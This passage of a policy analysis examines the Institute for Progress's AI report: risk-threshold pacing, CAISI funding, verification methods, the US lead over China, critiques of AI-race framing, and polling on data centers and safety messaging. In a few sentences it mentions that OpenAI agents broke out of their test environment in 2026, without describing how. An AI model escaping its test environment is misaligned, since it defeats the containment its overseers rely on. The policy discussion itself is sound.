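Fist and colleagues would make pacing conditional on whether companies cross risk thresholds. CAISI, with advice from AI companies and outside experts, would first decide which kinds of automated research are too risky and set thresholds for them. One threshold might be an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system such as RSA. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power out of that research and into other work, which could include making AI safer, strengthening society's defenses, or spreading existing AI.

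This is a good way to handle disagreement about whether AI research will speed up dramatically. People who doubt it will can accept a high threshold, since they don't expect anyone to reach it. The proposal is also milder than "pacing" suggests. Fist and colleagues write that paced research might still improve AI much faster than today, so their proposal would limit an acceleration rather than slow the present rate.

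The guidelines define the trigger more firmly than the response, since crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of moving resources. Fist and colleagues don't say what incentive would persuade a company to give up its most valuable research, and they don't ask the government or the companies to commit to the guidelines in advance. They do ask how long officials would have to decide. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, start from the observation that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI now. If dangerous jumps came weekly, a government that began deliberating after the first one would probably be too late.

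### Safety measures beside measures to lead

The report has 23 recommendations. Fist and colleagues would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and, in line with an earlier IFP proposal, 184 staff, some of whom would work inside AI companies. CAISI could also pay for computing power for the companies' safety teams, and it would have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, has recommended $50–100 million, so the request has support well outside the safety movement. In 2025 IFP wanted government evaluators chiefly to prevent surprises from abroad, but it now also wants them to watch for dangers in American companies' own research.

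To do that, CAISI would need to know how much research the companies have automated. Fist and colleagues ask Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. But they would let companies choose whether to disclose most figures on automation. A company near a threshold would have good reason to withhold them, and CAISI might then depend on what its staff inside the company could learn.

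Verification technology would let companies or countries check that others were keeping an agreement without seeing their secrets. Fist and colleagues describe several methods:

- Meters could record a data center's power use, since training tends to draw large, synchronized peaks and running a finished model draws less.
- Improved chips could report securely on the code they run.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of a data center's work, much as tax authorities audit a few returns.
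- An AI system that both sides trust could examine private data, report only whether someone broke the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

None of these is ready, and by optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would fund prototypes and run a contest. Teams would get small computing clusters, make mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheats. Without such technology, they warn, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing, because the only reliable ways to enforce a deal would be intrusive inspections or closing data centers.

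The Institute for Progress lists protecting model weights among the ways to extend the American lead in AI. It asks for guidelines for reaching Security Level 4 or 5 and for a prototype facility. RAND expects a proof of concept to cost $37–50 million. The main aim is to protect models from Chinese spies, but the facility would also be a safer place, for the public, to test models that might try to escape, as OpenAI's did.

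American leadership would not justify every safety measure equally well. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that some verification devices could give attackers more ways into a data center, so they want one facility built for security and another for verification. A company might eventually have to choose between protecting its model weights from China and letting China verify what it does with them.

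In the same part of the report, Fist and colleagues want Congress to speed up grid connections and the construction of power lines, and to create industrial zones where developers get faster permits in return for guaranteed benefits to the host community. Unlike Special Compute Zones, these zones would not require developers to protect their models better. Fist and colleagues also want American officials to use AI talks with China, planned for September 2026, to work on shared safety guidelines and verification. President Trump planned to meet President Xi that month, according to *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026).

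### Does a lead buy time?

The leadership argument is hardest to sustain when safety requires the leader to slow down, for example if an American company crosses a threshold and should stop its most productive research for six months. The Institute for Progress wants to extend the American lead first, to give the country "more time and leverage" for such a case.

Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which keeps their models about eight months ahead. Tighter export controls could raise that advantage to well over a hundred times and extend the lead by several months. Stopping distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, could add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate. Fist and colleagues say the lead might exceed two years in the best case.

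They don't show how these figures add up, but a rough reconstruction comes close. If every tenfold advantage in computing power is worth eight months:

- A hundredfold advantage: 2 × 8 = 16 months
- An end to distillation: 7 months
- Total: 23 months

A lead of more than two years therefore requires nearly every measure to work. The distillation estimate also comes from the industry that would benefit from a crackdown on distillation. The lead would disappear if someone stole the model weights, which is why IFP's security requests matter so much to this argument.

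Even part of that time would be valuable. Eight months, or about 240 days, is roughly half the 491-day wait for hospital updates. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organizations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left defenders about four months to prepare. With a two-year lead, most hospitals could have installed the patches.

But even with a lead over China, an American company that pauses may be overtaken by a domestic rival. The government would have to slow all American companies together. Fist and colleagues think it could enforce this through the threat of legal action, though they recommend no law that would do so. They write that a longer lead would make caution easier to justify and that companies "could" then move computing power to safety research, but nothing would oblige the United States to use its lead this way. After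 spending years and many billions of dollars getting ahead, the government may well not want to give up its lead, and thezvi, who supports the letter, doubts that the country would often be willing to use it up fully.

Few responses to this part of the report have been published. When Fist and Khan summarized it on *Noahpinion*, the blog of the economist Noah Smith, one reader asked how they could extend the lead and also steer companies away from building ever more capable models. The objection is partly right. Of the seven recommendations on the lead, those on chips, chipmaking equipment, distillation and stolen weights mostly hold China back or protect what America has, and they are compatible with slower research at home. The two on electricity and data centers would give American companies more capacity for the research that might need to be slowed. A reader of the second installment,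 Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, described it, mostly approvingly, as a playbook for a new cold war over AI.

Others have questioned the strategy without addressing IFP. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Fist and colleagues agree that it will spread eventually, so the two sides disagree about whether delaying it is worth the downsides. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, wants people to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to use it to justify more rivalry with Beijing.

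Rivalry with China could make a safety agreement harder to reach. Fist and colleagues want American spies to target Chinese regulators and AI executives while diplomats negotiate safety guidelines with China. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation while competing elsewhere. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because non-proliferation mainly restrained countries that didn't yet have nuclear weapons. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, which they mention when discussing verification, is a better precedent because it limited both rivals.

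A large American lead might even make China more willing to sign an agreement limiting the most advanced research. The limit would bind American companies first, so China would give up little and the United States would be the reluctant party. But if the agreement also kept the chip controls in place, China could reasonably suspect that it was meant to keep China behind.

IFP does not appear to have published a newer position on pacing since August 2026. Its report leaves open what the United States would trade for an agreement. Leverage is useful in a negotiation only if the stronger side will give something up, but Fist and colleagues ask for tighter controls without saying which ones Washington might later relax. The United States could base an offer on IFP's 2025 idea of looser limits for more secure chips, letting China buy more American chips if they carried verification technology,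 though every chip sold that way would shorten the American lead.

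## Does the framing concede too much to acceleration?

Acceleration means making AI capabilities advance faster, or the view that they should. The Institute for Progress (IFP) asks for security measures but often defends them with reasons an accelerationist would share, such as building more and staying ahead of China. Critics have four main complaints about arguments of this kind. Most of these critics are responding to the abundance movement or talk of an AI race rather than to IFP, so each complaint needs checking against what IFP has proposed.

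### Race language turned against safety

If the goal is to lead in AI, any rule that slows American companies looks like a step toward losing. Safety advocates may talk about the AI race so that people will listen to them, but their opponents can then use the same goal against them.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, gave an example in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* in May 2025. The Trump administration had just scrapped a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports to much of the world, which cleared the way for large sales to the Middle East. Leicht points out that this went against most of what frontier AI policy groups had advised. Yet the administration defended it with the same language about winning the AI race that those groups had repeated for months. He warns against overstating the groups' influence, and chipmakers had their own reasons to want the sales.

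Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows that the idea of a race can be used to justify conflicting policies. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, and Trump's officials use it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also funds IFP, so this criticism does not come from IFP's opponents.

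*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates a "nearly irresistible" case against regulation. That case prevailed in September 2026 even though leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump refused the slowdown because he saw AI leadership as central to the competition with China.

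The best reply is that safety laws would barely reduce America's lead, even if we accept that it is in a race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. It estimates that the laws under discussion, which mainly require companies to test models and disclose their safety plans, would add 1–2 percent to the cost of training. At 2 percent, the advantage would fall to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about two, according to IFP calculations that the essay cites. On these figures, people who care about the race have much more reason to worry about chip sales than about safety laws.

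That is a good answer to opponents of testing, but it doesn't help with pacing. Holding back a company's most productive research for months would cost far more than 2 percent. The administration has so far accepted safety measures that companies can decline. In June 2026 Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The arrangement is voluntary, and the government can't block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

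In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the idea of a race is both wrong and dangerous. Unlike a race, AI has no finish line, and knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Racing also rewards shortcuts on safety, and each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

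Even so, Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. They want leadership to mean having the most capable, reliable and safe AI, a definition IFP could adopt without changing many of its proposals. Their point about leaks also supports protecting model weights, although securing data centers doesn't stop knowledge from spreading through published papers or researchers who change jobs.

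This complaint is mainly about race rhetoric in general, and it applies only partly to IFP. Fist told Congress that DeepSeek was no "Sputnik moment," and IFP has opposed chip sales to China. But Leicht also warns in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that treating AI as a national security matter can make it one, and that officials can then make decisions about it out of public view. IFP's suggestion to keep parts of environmental reviews secret comes close to this.

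### Secure data centers and unsafe models

People who want to slow AI down have a more basic objection to trading faster construction for better security:

1. More computing power lets companies train more capable models sooner.
2. Nobody can yet reliably make the most capable models safe.
3. Guards, vetted staff and encryption stop people from stealing a model, but don't make the model itself safe.
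4. Therefore the trade brings the danger closer and merely protects it from thieves.

Arbel and Tokson argue that deploying a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) before anyone can align it would be like stockpiling nuclear weapons before developing safety protocols. They call racing to build one "a race toward a brick wall" and want measured pacing instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also warns that how hard a US national AI project is racing affects whether it can notice danger at all.

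The third premise is a little too strong, because a well-secured data center is also harder for a model to escape from. But nobody had stolen the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in 2026. IFP asks for research on how models work and for government evaluations, but it doesn't make either a central condition of getting power faster, whereas Biden's January 2025 order did so with evaluations.

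The usual reply is that companies would otherwise build abroad, where Washington has less control over security and the models would be equally dangerous but easier to steal. The strength of this reply depends on what limits AI development. If chips are scarce, companies will run the same chips somewhere, and a well-guarded American site is the better place. If electricity is scarce, supplying American power faster lets companies train bigger models sooner. IFP's proposed trade depends on electricity being scarce, since companies would otherwise have little reason to accept conditions in return for it. The reply therefore holds fully only if power is hard to get in America and easy to get elsewhere.

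Washington could also prevent much of the move abroad, because it controls exports of the best chips. The rule that Trump scrapped in 2025 would have limited how many could go to the Middle East. The threat of building abroad therefore comes partly from American policy, and someone who wanted AI to slow down could ask Washington to restore the limits rather than speed up permits at home.

Voters don't seem to find the reply persuasive either. In a May 2026 poll reported in *Data Centers* (2026), the Rainey Center told 1,010 registered voters that companies might build in other countries, including China, if America built too little. Even then, 48 percent wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, and 28 percent wanted to make building at home easier. The gap was 20 points, up from 10 in February.

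This complaint applies to IFP more directly than the other three. IFP wants to give companies more power for their data centers now, even while it prepares for a possible slowdown, and that is a real concession to acceleration. IFP can defend it only by showing that the security and the lead are worth more than the time lost.

### Abundance and the AI industry

Critics on the left suspect that the abundance agenda mostly serves AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that tech firms use the agenda to get scarce energy and public subsidies. It had expected abundance advocates to worry that data centers were using up renewable power, but found many of them siding with people who wanted to deregulate fossil fuels. The Open Markets Institute and the Revolving Door Project, two groups that oppose corporate power, similarly argue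 in a joint report that attacks on environmental laws suit the fossil fuel and AI industries, and that Trump's energy appointees have used abundance arguments to justify new fossil fuel projects.

The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, by Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, examines the abundance movement's financial ties to the technology industry. Two trade associations representing technology firms sponsored the Abundance 2025 conference. The members of one, Chamber of Progress, include Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. John Arnold, whose philanthropy often funds abundance work, joined Meta's board to advise on energy for data centers. IFP takes no corporate money, so the simplest version of this criticism doesn't apply to it, but much of its funding still comes from technology fortunes.

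An idea's funding doesn't show whether it is wrong. Gyauch-Lewis has a better argument about the idea itself. Abundance advocates say that America can't build because too many people can block projects, yet companies are building data centers across the country. Where residents do stop or delay one, they often use the community meetings, air quality standards and lawsuits that abundance advocates want to weaken. In Memphis, residents had no chance to object to the pollution from a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI began running without going through the permitting process. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements.

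Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. In September 2025, a Heatmap poll found the public about evenly split, with 44 percent in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. By February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them. A Gallup poll found that 7 in 10 respondents opposed AI data centers in their area, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). These polls asked different questions, which may explain some of the change. Several places, including Prince George's County in Maryland and counties around Atlanta, have paused construction.

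In *An Argument with The Argument*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) quotes a response on the movement's behalf from Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the abundance magazine *The Argument*. Demsas says that data center developers have little trouble building and don't need a movement to help them, and that the legislation core abundance groups are working on has nothing to do with data centers. Gyauch-Lewis replies that local opposition has blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of projects, and that Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organizing group, names AI as one of its five core policy areas.

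Demsas's answer may work for a housing group, but it can't work for IFP, which wrote a series on building data centers faster. If developers have little trouble building, they don't need the trade IFP proposes. If Gyauch-Lewis is right about the blocked projects, federal help is worth a lot to companies, but partly because it lets them override local opposition. IFP's objection to Biden's clean power rule is also close to what AI Now complained about.

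IFP would answer that it wants data centers with conditions attached. Voters seem to like that combination. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between allowing a local data center and banning it (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). They favored the ban by 57 percent to 21 when the data center came with no AI rules, but favored the data center by 47 to 38 when it came with guardrails on safety, security, transparency and jobs. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its guardrails were much broader than IFP's, but the 19-point drop in support for a ban is large.

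IFP would offer data center construction in exchange for security. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Senate candidate, would instead withhold construction to get rules. OPB quotes him as saying that officials can't approve any more data centers "until we have federal-level guardrails." A moratorium like his would restore the leverage that the July 2025 order gave up.

### New wording for an old agenda

Leicht also argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that changing the words won't fool anyone. If a head of AI safety returns to Congress as a head of AI security and asks for the same things, officials will recognize him. He thinks adding secure data centers and tough export controls to the old list of requests hasn't helped much because support from both parties "has to be bought." In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, he adds that a group that courts Republicans may fail to influence them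 and still lose the Democrats' support.

He makes an exception for people who have long favored American progress, worried about Chinese competition and warned against overregulation, because they already agree with the Trump administration on these points and should say so. IFP mostly fits this description. It has called for faster progress and less red tape since 2022, and it began *Compute in America* in June 2024, before Trump won the election. It has also made concessions to hold its position, rejecting licenses for large models and not asking for the power to stop a release. IFP's 2026 report fits less well because it asks for mandatory disclosure and preparations for pacing, and someone who liked IFP for its work on permits could reasonably ask what changed.

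The opposite charge is that such groups bring in regulation under a pro-innovation label. Astral Codex Ten mentions a *Washington Examiner* article that traced some of the strongest bills on American AI supremacy to "effective altruists" in Washington. Transformer connects Biden's chip controls with people from institutions that Open Philanthropy funded. Open Philanthropy also funds IFP, so IFP is open to the same suspicion, but its reports openly discuss the dangers of advanced AI.

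Some bargaining between the two camps may be good. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht favors a deal that gives safety advocates federal rules for frontier models and accelerationists a federal override of state AI laws. IFP's trade of permits for security is a smaller deal of the same kind. The public would be harder to persuade of Leicht's deal, since only 16 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute poll wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

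### Whether the messages persuade

Nobody appears to have tested IFP's framing itself. A proper test would describe one policy, such as a pilot data center at Security Level 5, and randomly vary whether the reason given for it is innovation, China or safety. The published studies come close to this test in different ways.

The closest evidence is an experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from before ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assigned Americans to read one of several short articles. One said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war, and a third gave the same warning but appealed to common humanity. The stay-ahead article did little, and only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military AI investment by 27 percent. But the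 researchers didn't test a message about innovation or ask about security measures.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. They showed people quotations without saying who had written them:

| Message | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV: AI builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | not given |
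| Sam Altman: AI will speed up scientific progress | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser: cut red tape so American companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen: developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

The science message did slightly better than the one about winning, which is mildly encouraging for IFP's emphasis on medicine and research. But people agreed or disagreed with whole statements, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reason in each one. Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized test of how voters react to candidates. Backing faster permits for AI power plants hurt candidates with Democrats, while Republicans nationally were roughly neutral.

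In the Rainey Center poll, arguments for data centers based on lower property taxes and blue-collar jobs were more persuasive than the argument about beating China. Each of eight arguments gained more support than it lost, but the net gain was 36 points for lower property taxes and 35 for blue-collar jobs, compared with 30 for beating China. Voters also ranked beating China last among seven priorities for data centers. The net gains are based on people's own reports of how an argument affected them, which often exaggerate the effect.

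Safety messages work better when they describe something that happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated scripts moment by moment. Warnings from AI executives left conservatives unconvinced about catastrophic risk. When the researchers replaced them with the story of OpenAI's escaped agents, both conservatives and liberals took the risk more seriously. The techno-optimist script did badly because people didn't believe its promises about health and the economy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, with 1,063 people, in which messages about jobs and children motivated people most and messages about extinction least.

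In spring 2025, 72 percent of Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). But when pollsters ask people to choose between leadership and safety, they usually choose safety. In April 2026, most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, asked people to choose between sets of AI rules and found that they generally preferred safety to innovation.

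So IFP's framing is probably not the best one for the general public. That may not matter much, because IFP mostly writes for officials, and none of these studies measured how well the framing persuades them.

### The November 2026 midterms

Leicht warned that Republicans might well lose the midterms and that groups close to them would then struggle to win back Democrats. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They take control in January 2027, so it is too early to know which think tanks they will listen to.

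The midterm campaign gives some hints. From January to August, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centers, according to an NPR analysis carried by MPR News (2026). Over $22 million of that supported Republicans and more than $21 million supported Democrats. Both sides mostly argued that data centers get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and need reining in. According to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, the Republican Senate campaign committee complained that candidates couldn't fix the technology industry's "toxic brand."

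Leicht expected trouble from association with the wrong party. For IFP, association with data centers may be worse, and that would have been a problem whichever party won. Leicht also wrote in 2025 that safety was "no vote winner yet." Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI decided few races, but that pro-safety campaign groups did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly. This is weak evidence against his claim, since candidates can win for many reasons.

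His warning still applies to the China argument. In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans but only 34 percent of Democrats considered American leadership in AI important, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The AI Policy Institute found more agreement on testing, with 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supporting national security testing of AI models, and 72 percent of each party wanting mandatory safety tests before release. With the new Congress, IFP may find it easier to win support for security than for construction, the reverse of its experience in 2025.
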